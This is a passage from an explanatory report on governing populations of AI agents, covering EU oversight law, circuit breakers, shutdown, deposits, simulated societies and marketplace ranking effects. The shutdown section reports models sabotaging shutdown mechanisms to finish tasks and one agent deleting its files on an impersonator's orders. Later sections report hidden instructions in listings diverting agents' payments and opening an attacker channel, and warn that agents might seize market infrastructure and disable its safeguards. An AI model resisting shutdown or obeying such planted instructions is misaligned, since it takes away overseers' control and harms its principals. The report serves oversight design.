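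How a company groups its agents also matters. In *Monitoring Teams* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2024), a principal divides agents into groups and sees one joint result for each group. To make hard work the only stable outcome, rather than one of several, the principal should always use all of its monitoring capacity.

### The EU's human oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately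 confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

This duty, like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment agent in November 2027 and use it for years without the duty applying.

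The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that an agent counts as an AI system, and the duties that apply to it depend on what it does and whose rights it affects. As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), reports that the first standard, on quality management, appeared that month and the rest were still in development.

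Article 14 fits a single agent much better than a population. Suppose an employer's agent screens applicants, and applicants send their own agents to answer its questions. The employer must have someone who can understand, override and stop its agent. But stopping it has no effect on the applicants' agents, which may all have learned the same trick for passing the screening. The platform that hosts the exchange is best placed to notice this pattern, but it may have no duty under Article 14 if it neither supplied nor deployed the screening agent.

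The existing text arguably covers some of this already, because oversight must suit the system's "context of use", and that context includes the other agents it encounters. A supplier that expects its agent to negotiate with unfamiliar agents would then have to give the employer a way to monitor those exchanges. Nannini and colleagues go further, concluding that a high-risk agent whose behaviour changes during use can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace those changes.

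## Ways to slow, stop and steer a population of agents

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that someone can stop a high-risk AI system, but stopping a population of agents is rarely a single act. Most alarms are false, a full halt interrupts thousands of harmless agents, and work that an agent has already handed to others may continue after that agent stops. Operators therefore also need milder measures, and ways to deter misconduct by making it unprofitable.

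### From a rate limit to a full halt

Under singular governance, the organisation can apply every measure in this table to any of its agents. Under the other two tiers, different parties hold different powers.

| Measure | Typical trigger | Who can apply it under federated governance | Who can apply it in an open environment | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | A burst of messages or orders | The operator, or a company for its own agents | Each service, for the requests it receives | Delay |
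| Higher fee per action | Heavy use of a shared resource | The operator | Each service, for its own use | Useful but low-value work stops |
| Restricted permissions | An agent acts outside its usual task | The agent's company, or the operator for tools on its platform | The agent's owner, or each service for its own tools | Some tasks fail halfway |
| Quarantine of one agent | Signs that someone has hijacked it | The operator or the agent's company | Its owner; others can only refuse to deal with it | One principal loses its agent, and partners wait |
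| Partial halt | Similar failures in many agents | The operator | Nobody, unless the services involved agree | Honest users of that section lose business |
| Full halt | A cascade that milder measures have not contained | The operator, on its own platform only | Nobody | Everyone loses business, and essential services may fail |

Tomašev and colleagues propose automating such a scale with tiered circuit breakers. The mildest tier slows particular agents or raises their transaction costs, and the most severe pauses all non-essential activity until someone has identified the cause. Possible triggers include a jump in transactions between agents, one group taking over a resource, and unusually fast creation of new tools. Idowu and colleagues suggest quarantining a suspect agent in stages, first confining it to low-value deals under closer scrutiny, then suspending it, and barring it permanently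 only after repeated or severe violations.

The right measure depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. If p is that probability, B is the harm that a measure would prevent and C is its cost when the alarm is false, the measure is worthwhile when

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a hijacked agent would do €10,000 of harm.

| Measure | Harm prevented | Cost if the alarm is false | Worthwhile when p is above |
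|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | €5,000 | €10 | 0.2% |
| Quarantine | €9,000 | €500 | 5.3% |
| Full halt | €10,000 | €1,000,000 | 99% |

In the earlier monitoring example, fewer than 1% of the alarms were real. That probability is high enough to justify the rate limit but not the quarantine. The operator could slow the agent at once and quarantine it only if a closer check raised the probability that the alarm was real. Slowing the agent also lowers an outbreak's reproduction number, because the agent contacts fewer others. A full halt makes sense only when the harm could spread across the platform, which makes B far larger.

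A partial halt requires controls that can separate the affected group from everyone else. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic disputed the need for the order, but it could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Global access returned only on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter against a known way around its safeguards.

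Failing to stop a system may be the more common problem. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm from AI, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal authority in cases of informational and economic harm, and mostly technical capacity in cases involving physical harm or agentic systems. Stopping probably fails less often than 80% of the time, because a system stopped early enough may never appear in a database of harms.

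### Lessons from stock-market halts

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades. In the United States, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, pauses again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The first two pauses don't apply near the end of the day. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, and an industry working group later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

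Even a very short pause can help. Reid and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to briefly wipe about $1 trillion off US share values. The price of one heavily traded futures contract stabilised just after an automatic five-second pause in its trading. But many individual shares traded on other systems, and some kept falling after the pause.

The prospect of a halt can also speed up the selling that the halt is meant to stop. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose trading stops at a 5% fall and the market is already down 4%. An investor who would have waited now risks being unable to sell, so they sell immediately and push the price closer to the limit.

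China's experience in January 2016 fits this pattern. Its new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. Prices hit the second limit within minutes of the restart on 4 January, the rule's first day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators dropped the rule after four trading days. Investors might have sold just as quickly without it, so this evidence is only suggestive. The narrow gap between the limits probably made things worse.

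The case for circuit breakers in agent populations still rests mainly on an analogy with these markets. Agents could make the magnet effect stronger, because thousands of them can calculate how close a limit is every second and react together. Tomašev et al. and Reid et al. recommend hiding the trigger conditions, mainly so that agents can't stay just below them. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect, but agents could infer the limit from past halts, and a company that can't see the rule would struggle to contest a wrongful stop. Another option is a delay that lengthens gradually as activity rises, so that there is no single cutoff for agents to rush to act before.

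### Work that outlives the agent

Someone who stops an agent that has delegated work also has to stop the agents it delegated to. If a purchasing agent has asked three others to find suppliers, switching off the purchasing agent leaves those three running, perhaps with permission to spend money. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which each agent that receives a stop signal passes it on to the agents it started.

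A stop signal passed from agent to agent may not reach them all. Suppose an agent starts three others and each of those starts three more, which makes 12 below the first. If each stop message gets through 95% of the time, about one of the 12 keeps running on average. A crashed agent can't pass the message on. Reid and colleagues therefore also recommend time limits, after which an agent shuts down by itself, and caps on the number of agents and the resources they use. If permission to run lasts ten minutes and only a working parent can renew it, an agent whose parent has failed stops within ten minutes.

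Delegated tasks are harder to track across company boundaries. An agent that requests a task over A2A can ask to cancel it, but can't see whether the other agent has passed part of the work to a third agent. A shared framework could require every delegated task to carry the original task's identifier and an address for stop messages, but in an open environment, nobody can make the recipient obey those messages.

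Different companies may also control different parts of a single system. Perez points out that a model's developer, the company deploying it and the owner of the servers can each stop only part of the system. In the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. It could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it could not switch them off. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

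An agent might also resist being shut down. Perez cites experiments with 13 models in which some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. Those tests put models under unusual pressure, and the rate of resistance was about 16% in a benchmark with more realistic scenarios. Agents also sometimes obey the wrong person. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's.

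Both failures are reasons to put the stop mechanism outside the model. Separate software carries out the model's requests, so revoking that software's access stops the agent from acting, whatever the model writes. This holds as long as the agent has no other access and the system checks who ordered the stop.

### Undoing work and starting again

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can cause harm. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, where cutting the power may release pressure that the process was containing. An agent stopped halfway through a purchase may have paid for the goods but not arranged delivery. Software should therefore define safe stopping points, such as before payment or after the supplier has confirmed the whole order.

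To undo completed work, people need a record of each action and of the actions that depended on it. They reverse the latest action first, for example cancelling a delivery before the order. Google Cloud has called for "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that people can reverse them as a unit. Some actions, such as sending a confidential file, can't be undone. For transactions, Reid and colleagues suggest a clearance period before a deal becomes final, which gives principals time to intervene but also slows every honest deal.

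Restarting everything at once can overload the platform. Suppose agents make 1,000 requests a minute and a one-hour halt leaves 60,000 waiting. If the platform can handle 1,200 a minute, it can clear only 200 of the waiting requests a minute while keeping up with new ones, so clearing the queue takes five hours. Without a limit on how fast waiting requests are released, the surge could trip the circuit breaker again. Agents also need to check that prices and permissions are still valid, and that any order they were placing did not already go through before the halt.

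Tomašev and colleagues call for procedures to safely resume operation if an interruption proves unwarranted. Existing law gives little guidance on this. Perez surveyed 40 sets of AI rules and guidelines and found that seven contained binding requirements on stopping. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could run again.

### Two principles from Singapore

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, two of which directly concern stopping a population of them.

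| | Interruptibility | Multi-agent stability |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | People can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent, and it can't tamper with the controls | The system withstands failures that arise from interaction |
| Developers | Build controls outside the agent's reasoning | Set rules for delegation and sharing context |
| Deployers | Decide what triggers intervention | Test agents together, even if each passed alone |
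| Shared duty | Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs reverses its effects | Design controls for the whole system and test across deployments |

The interruptibility principle is better established in practice. Besides Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a Chinese safety framework calls for circuit breakers and "one-click control" of highly autonomous operations. Casper and Mindermann describe multi-agent stability as one of the newest principles in agent governance. Some controls already exist, such as Anthropic's limits on how many agents can run at once in a session and how far they can delegate.

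The two principles can conflict. If a company stops an agent that dozens of others rely on for stock levels, those agents may wait indefinitely or all turn to the same alternative. Testing an interruption on one agent alone wouldn't reveal this, so companies should practise stopping agents while the rest of the system is running. The companion report also leaves retiring agents to future work, including how to revoke their access and end tasks they left running in the background.

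### Charges and deposits

A charge on harmful side effects reduces what an agent gains by harming others. In the harvesting game described earlier, one greedy agent in a group of four gained 6 units and caused the other three to lose 51 in total. A charge of 51 would reflect the full harm, but any charge above 6 would make greed unprofitable. In the group of 64, the greedy agent gained 39, so a charge just above 6 would not deter it.

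Tomašev and colleagues apply this idea to a database that many agents search. An agent would pay little to add new, verifiable information but a high fee to add text that is 95% redundant with existing entries, because duplicates make everyone's searches slower and less accurate. They concede that redundancy is sometimes useful, so the fee must be based on a measure of value suited to each database.

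They also suggest tiny charges on interactions between agents to discourage spam. At €0.001 per message, an agent that sends 500 messages a day pays €0.50, and one that sends ten million pays €10,000. Unlike a cap, a fee lets through urgent work that is worth the price. But it also lets a rich principal keep doing harm, and an operator that keeps the money has a reason to set the fee too high.

A deposit, or stake, is money that an agent's principal loses if the agent misbehaves. Suppose cheating gains G, and the operator detects it with probability p and takes the deposit S. Cheating stops being profitable when the expected loss pS is at least G:

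S ≥ G / p

If an agent can gain €100 by cheating and has a 20% chance of being caught, the deposit must be €500 to deter it. If the chance is only 1%, the deposit must be €10,000. Taking back the gain as well reduces the €500 deposit to €400. The deposit also has to grow with the number of deals an agent has open. If the agent cheats in ten such deals at once, it gains €1,000 and has an 89% chance of losing a single €500 deposit, so cheating is still profitable.

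Deposits also cost honest agents money. If the operator wrongly takes the €500 deposit in 1% of tasks, the average loss is €5 a task, which may exceed the profit on a small job. Large deposits keep out small businesses too. Tomašev and colleagues propose having an independent AI overseer decide whether misconduct occurred and send the deposit to the victim or an insurance pool. An operator that kept the deposit would profit from false accusations.

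### Rules and sanctions in simulated societies

Deposits and fines work only if losing money changes what an agent does. It apparently did in the market experiment in *Institutional AI* (2026), where sellers chose how much to produce and could collude by dividing the market between them. The experiment compared no governance, written rules alone, and rules backed by software that monitored the market and imposed escalating penalties. In 90 runs of each, severe collusion occurred in 50% with no governance, 44% with written rules alone and 6% with enforcement. A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, proposes keeping the rules, each agent's status and its past sanctions in a public record that regulators can inspect without seeing the agents' code.

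Sanctions failed in a simulated town. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt Emergence World, a simulation in which agents live together and can work, vote, steal, fight and set fire to buildings. In the original simulation, a town of Grok agents lost all ten residents within four days. The new study also used Grok agents and covered 79 runs under different forms of enforcement.

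Software that blocked harmful actions before they took effect kept the town free of crime in every run, stopping 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs. This result is partly due to the experiment's design, because the agents had no way to attack the software. Such software can also block only violations that a program can define, such as a command to steal, and can't detect whether a message is misleading.

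Punishing crimes afterwards worked less well, even with good evidence. When victims could report crimes from anywhere, a signed record of every action proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses alone. Agents committed fewer crimes with the record in four of five paired runs, but a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about 19% of the time. Punished agents typically committed another crime within about one simulated hour, and some attacked the agents that had reported them. In one of the studies, one agent, whose prompt encouraged crime, received 54 of the 57 sanctions.

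That prompt may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. A fine works directly against a seller's goal of making a profit, but not against the goal of an agent instructed to cause trouble. How agents learn also matters. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Chica and colleagues in which collusion between Q-learning programs fell towards zero as the penalty rose. Those programs adjust their future choices after every penalty, whereas a language model agent may only have a note of the penalty in its memory.

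*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several remedies in one market. Each of 18 agents produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 for each needed unit it consumed, so making two units and swapping both left it 4 points ahead. But an agent could take its partner's goods and deliver nothing.

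Ng and Shen tested eight conditions, including a baseline with communication alone, reputation scores, contracts with a 6-point penalty for breach, a court, and sanctions that took points from the agent imposing them. Over 200 rounds, they added as many as 16 disruptive agents. Mediation, in which a neutral program carries out trades that agents delegate to it, performed best. Ng and Shen then tried six versions of a prompt designed to defeat mediation. The most effective version cut honest agents' gains by 13.3%, but trade continued.

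Mediation's success fits the evidence from the simulated town because a mediator can complete both sides of a trade or cancel it, leaving less misconduct to punish. Where nobody can impose a mediator, agents may still protect themselves by refusing to deal with cheats. Ng and Shen cite work by Fu and colleagues in which cooperation rose from 19% to 85% when agents had reputations and could cut links to uncooperative agents.

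Mediators and blocking software both require trust in whoever runs them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this by dividing the town's agents among three organisations, one of which ran the central host. An honest host prevented all crime, but a dishonest one let through 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same tactics led to no crimes or false convictions in ten runs. The researchers designed the record system themselves and used only one model, but they registered their plans in advance and published all the runs.

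### General intelligence from many agents

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies many of these tools to a larger risk. Its "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first emerge from many specialised agents that can't do everything alone. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could search for company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth coordinate the work. Developers usually expect AGI to arrive as a single system instead.

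The argument is partly economic, since a specialist may be cheaper than the most powerful model and common protocols make it easy to find and hire. The group as a whole could become generally capable without anyone noticing, because no single agent would have changed much. But the paper also relies on gaps in what individual models can do, and Reid and colleagues describe rapid improvement since late 2024, especially in software. If one model can do nearly everything at a reasonable price, there is less need to combine specialists.

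Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence:

- **Market design:** rules, charges, deposits and circuit breakers that shape how agents interact.
- **Baseline agent safety:** tests that each agent must pass before entry, including whether people can interrupt it.
- **Monitoring and oversight:** people and software that look for dangerous patterns, including sudden jumps in what a group can do.
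- **Regulation:** liability, insurance, standards and limits on concentrations of power.

The layers would surround a gated market, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through approved connections, and people would check important outputs before they took effect. Each agent would need an identity tied to its legal owner and a registered role that determined its permissions. Barriers inside the market would, for instance, stop an agent that runs code from directly calling one with access to sensitive data.

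If each of the four layers independently misses 10% of dangerous events, one event in 10,000 gets past them all. But if all four rely on the same identity registry, and a fault in it disables them all 1% of the time, about one in 100 gets through.

### Whether a market is easier to govern

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because overseers can regulate visible transactions instead of trying to align hidden reasoning. The simulated town gives this some support, since its software blocked crimes without anyone knowing why the agents attempted them. But no experiment has compared the two approaches with AGI-level systems, and overseers who watch transactions can still miss a problem, as when sellers collude without exchanging messages.

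**Leakage.** A gated market is useful only if its results reach the outside world, and any channel that lets them out could also let out harm. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that agents might manipulate or overwhelm the people who check outputs. Agents may also open new channels. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs, in which hidden instructions made an OpenClaw agent set up a chat connection to an attacker.

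Competition can discourage safety checks because they take time and money. If the checks raise the price of a job from €1.00 to €1.10 and buyers can't see the difference in safety, the unsafe agent wins the work. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates would let careful agents charge more. That could work if an uncertified agent caused its buyer an extra €50 loss once in 400 jobs, because avoiding that loss would be worth 12.5 cents a job, more than the 10 cents the checks add. It wouldn't work if the loss fell on strangers, unless the market also charged for that harm, and a market that did so could lose its agents to a laxer one.

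**No authority in open environments.** Nobody can halt every agent in an open environment or make every agent join the gated market. Someone who runs OpenClaw with an open model at home doesn't need an operator's permission. Large services could refuse to deal with agents outside the market, which would give owners a strong reason to join but would also give the market's operator power over who can do business. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful company, or the agents themselves, could take control of the central infrastructure and disable its safeguards or turn them against others. A shared record that every company can check would make cheating harder to hide, but the companies would still have to agree on who writes the rules.

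## How marketplace rules decide which sellers agents choose

The operator of a gated market could shut a seller out. But an operator that admits every seller still influences which ones get business, because it decides what buyers' agents see, in what order and when.

### A purchase from search to payment

Suppose a customer wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. This is one of the requests that Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, gave to agents in a simulated market built at Microsoft. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, asks their agents about prices and amenities, receives offers and pays for one. In a real marketplace, the operator makes choices that matter at every step:

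| Step | What the agents do | What the operator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The buyer's agent describes what it wants | Which sellers the search finds, and how many |
| Ranking | It reads the results | The order, the badges and whether sellers can pay for a place |
| Questions | It asks sellers' agents for details | What a listing must state up front |
| Offers | Sellers' agents reply with a price | Whether offers arrive one by one or all together |
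| Negotiation | The two sides haggle | Whether prices are fixed, and who can see past prices |
| Payment | The buyer's agent accepts an offer | The fees, and what later buyers learn about the result |

### Search quality and the number of options

The larger version of Microsoft's market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities. Bansal and colleagues scored a purchase as

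utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items. If that average is $20, the value is $40, so a customer who pays $20 for a perfect match gains $20. A customer who requires live music and pays $15 at a restaurant without it loses $15.

The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several small open models. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came close to the highest total utility customers could have achieved. All the models did worse with a more realistic search, where they had to write their own queries and page through the results. The commercial models still beat a simple rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignores amenities.

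Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its choices. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with long lists talk to more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early offer from one of them. Shortening the list therefore shifts some of the decision from the agent's habits to the operator's search engine.

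Some businesses in the simulation cheated by inventing awards, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants or hiding instructions in their descriptions. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but hidden instructions often diverted all payments from GPT-4o and two of the small open models to the businesses that used them. A marketplace operator could prevent some of this by checking awards and removing hidden instructions before it publishes a listing.

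### The value of answering first

Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. First offers won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, while third offers usually won less than 10%. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each chose the first offer every time. In search results, however, strong models chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of position.

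These percentages don't measure how much buyers lose when their agents take the first offer. If all the offers are equally good, they lose nothing. The loss depends on how much better a later offer has to be before the agent will wait for it.

Suppose two sellers offer the same item, which costs each of them 80 to supply. Seller A charges 100 and answers first, and seller B charges 90. Each buyer's agent takes the first offer 90% of the time and otherwise picks the cheaper one. A makes 90% of the sales, and buyers pay 99 on average, though they could all have paid 90. The table shows what B could do if A changes nothing.

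| B's choice | B's share of sales | B's profit per buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 10% | 1.00 |
| Cut its price to 85 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Answer first, still at 90 | 100% | 10.00 |
| Answer first and charge 99 | 100% | 19.00 |

Cutting the price halves seller B's profit because the lower price attracts no extra buyers. Answering faster multiplies B's profit by ten, and B can then also raise its price.

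The faster seller, A, has little reason to compete on price. While A is first and B charges 90, A could win every sale by charging just under 90, for a profit of almost 10 per buyer. But at any price above about 91, A earns more from only the 90% of buyers whose agents don't compare. The main limit on A's price is how much those agents are willing to pay.

A marketplace operator could remove the advantage of speed by collecting sealed offers until a deadline and then showing them all together. *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (2026) analyses a similar problem in auctions for the right to build blocks of cryptocurrency transactions. Fast bidders in those auctions benefit only if they learn something about rival bids before the deadline, but the auctioneer may be tempted to leak early bids to them. An operator that also sells its own products would have the same temptation.

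Sealed offers also don't help much if the agent takes whichever offer is listed first. If the operator in the example shows both offers in random order and the agent still takes the top one 90% of the time, B makes 55% of the sales and the average price is 94.50. Random order is fairer to sellers, but buyers get the full benefit only if their agents compare prices.

No published study appears to have repeated Microsoft's first-offer test with the leading models of late 2026. Related experiments suggest that the habit depends on training and on the type of market:

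- In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's agent without special training pursued the buyer with the highest opening bid and settled for 25 cents above cost. After training, it treated opening bids as uninformative, held out and got $32.50 from a buyer with a larger budget.
- In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), buyers and sellers posted prices in an auction. Sellers' agents on a small GPT model mostly waited for the gap between the two sides to close. But the first price posted still influenced the opening offers from the other side.
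- *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that the final price in negotiations between frontier models still depended heavily on the first proposal.

A newer agent may therefore be more willing to wait but still pay more because the first seller it heard from asked a high price.

### Position, labels and wording

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested how agents choose from a page of products. Their mock online shop showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied each product's position, labels, price and ratings, so they could measure the effect of each. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which the probability of buying product i is

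exp(Uᵢ) / (exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈))

Uᵢ is the product's appeal to the agent. Adding β to Uᵢ multiplies the odds of a purchase by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06, nearly tripling the odds. The table shows how several changes affect a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
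| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Position also had a large effect. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the last two. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. A seller can therefore gain from an advertisement that buys a better position, even though the "Sponsored" label makes agents less likely to choose the product.

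Telling the agents to ignore position did little to weaken these preferences, and position still mattered when the agents received a plain list of data instead of a web page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller could suddenly lose customers without changing anything.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) later measured these effects in money in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed agents two matched products, added a sales message to one, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. At equal prices, two of the messages seemed about equally powerful, since GPT-4o almost always chose a product described as "Only a few left in stock" or "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers". But the first message offset a price increase of only 1.6%, compared with 12.9% for the second.

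The advantage of being listed first was at most 3.2% for the models that were highly sensitive to price, and 14% for GPT-4o mini. Both figures are far smaller than the doubling Allouah and colleagues found. The results probably differ because a price gap is obvious between two matched products but much harder to weigh among eight products that differ in many ways.

The strongest evidence on newer models is *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), which had 28 models choose among real New York hotels. Five small open models took the first option 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to differences between the hotels. More capable models chose more consistently, but they differed in what they chose. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 chose rooms averaging $247 a night, while Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini chose rooms averaging $393. The choice of model can therefore affect a traveller's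 bill more than the order of the list does.

Listing order still affects which option agents choose when the options are otherwise similar. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small versions of GPT-5.4 chose between identical listings for software tools, and they picked the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second. Claude favoured the second. The GPT models also gave empty praise as much weight as verifiable claims, and sometimes picked a tool that couldn't do the job because of it.

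Sellers can use agents to find wording that attracts buyers' agents. Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's description after seeing every product's sales. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but the best one raised market share by 23.6 points. The gains may not last once every seller does this. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (2026) simulated many providers that kept rewriting their profiles to attract buyers' agents, and the agents' choices got worse.

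An operator that runs the buyer's assistant can also influence the buyer directly. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book through an ordinary search page or a chatbot. Many more people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot actively promoted sponsored books than when a search page listed them first. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), the chatbot's users were not significantly less likely to keep their book when offered $1 instead. The persuasion clearly changed what people chose, but there is less evidence that it left them worse off.

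### Stronger agents get better deals

When prices are negotiable, the result also depends on which model each side uses. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees and their belongings. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then an agent with a $100 budget traded for them. Nobody could intervene once trading began. In the market where people actually exchanged the goods afterward, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

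Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for comparison. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the more powerful Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Together, these effects imply that an item would cost about $5 more if the seller had Opus and the buyer had Haiku than the other way round. The average price was only $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

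People mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, so the price gaps could be quite different among strangers or businesses.

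Other studies differ on how reliably stronger models get better deals. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models generally bargained better and that the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. But *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between size and results. Stronger models can also benefit both sides. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the most capable models achieved 98.9% of the possible joint gain and the least capable achieved 91.0%, although the most capable took longer.

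An operator could narrow the gap by requiring fixed prices or by showing both sides what similar items recently sold for. But fixed prices would also prevent some useful bargains, such as a discount on a bike that needs repairs. The earlier experiments on collusion between sellers showed that rivals may find it easier to keep prices high when they can see what each other charges.

### When a platform and its sellers exploit the same bias

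A platform and its sellers can both profit from a weakness in buyers' agents without agreeing to do so. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, calls this "vertical" because the platform and the sellers do different jobs in the same sale, whereas the members of an ordinary cartel are rivals.

The simulation had one platform, six sellers and one buyer's agent. The platform decided how much its ranking depended on sellers' payments rather than on quality, which products got a badge, and whether to add a decoy (an option that makes another one look better). Sellers decided how much to bid for a good position and how manipulative to make their descriptions. Both learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, using the Q-learning method from the earlier pricing experiments. The buyer's agent was a formula rather than a language model:

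U = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

The bias term added 0.90 for a place in the top three and another 0.40 for first place, plus amounts for badges, decoys and manipulative wording. The agent then chose by the same exponential rule as in Allouah and colleagues' work. Affonso measured consumer surplus, defined as the chosen product's quality minus its price, and averaged it over 100 runs.

| Who learned | Consumer surplus | Change |
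|---|---|---|
| Nobody (honest sellers, ranking by quality) | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the two effects had only added up, consumers would have lost 17.4%. The other 19.7 percentage points came from the strategies reinforcing each other. Manipulative wording works best near the top of the list. When the platform ranks by quality, the best products are at the top and their sellers earn more per sale to spend on promotion, so manipulation mostly steers buyers towards good products. When the platform sells places, sellers of poor products can buy the top ones and get the same benefit from manipulative wording.

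Affonso therefore thinks the platform's ranking determines whether the sellers' tactics help or harm consumers. To test this, Affonso fixed the weight that the ranking gave to payments and let only the sellers learn. Consumers gained 7% to 9% from the sellers' learning at every weight tested up to 0.67, but lost 69% when the ranking depended entirely on payments (a weight of 1). Affonso describes this as a switch, but the test included no weights between 0.67 and 1, so the harm might start well before a platform stops considering quality.

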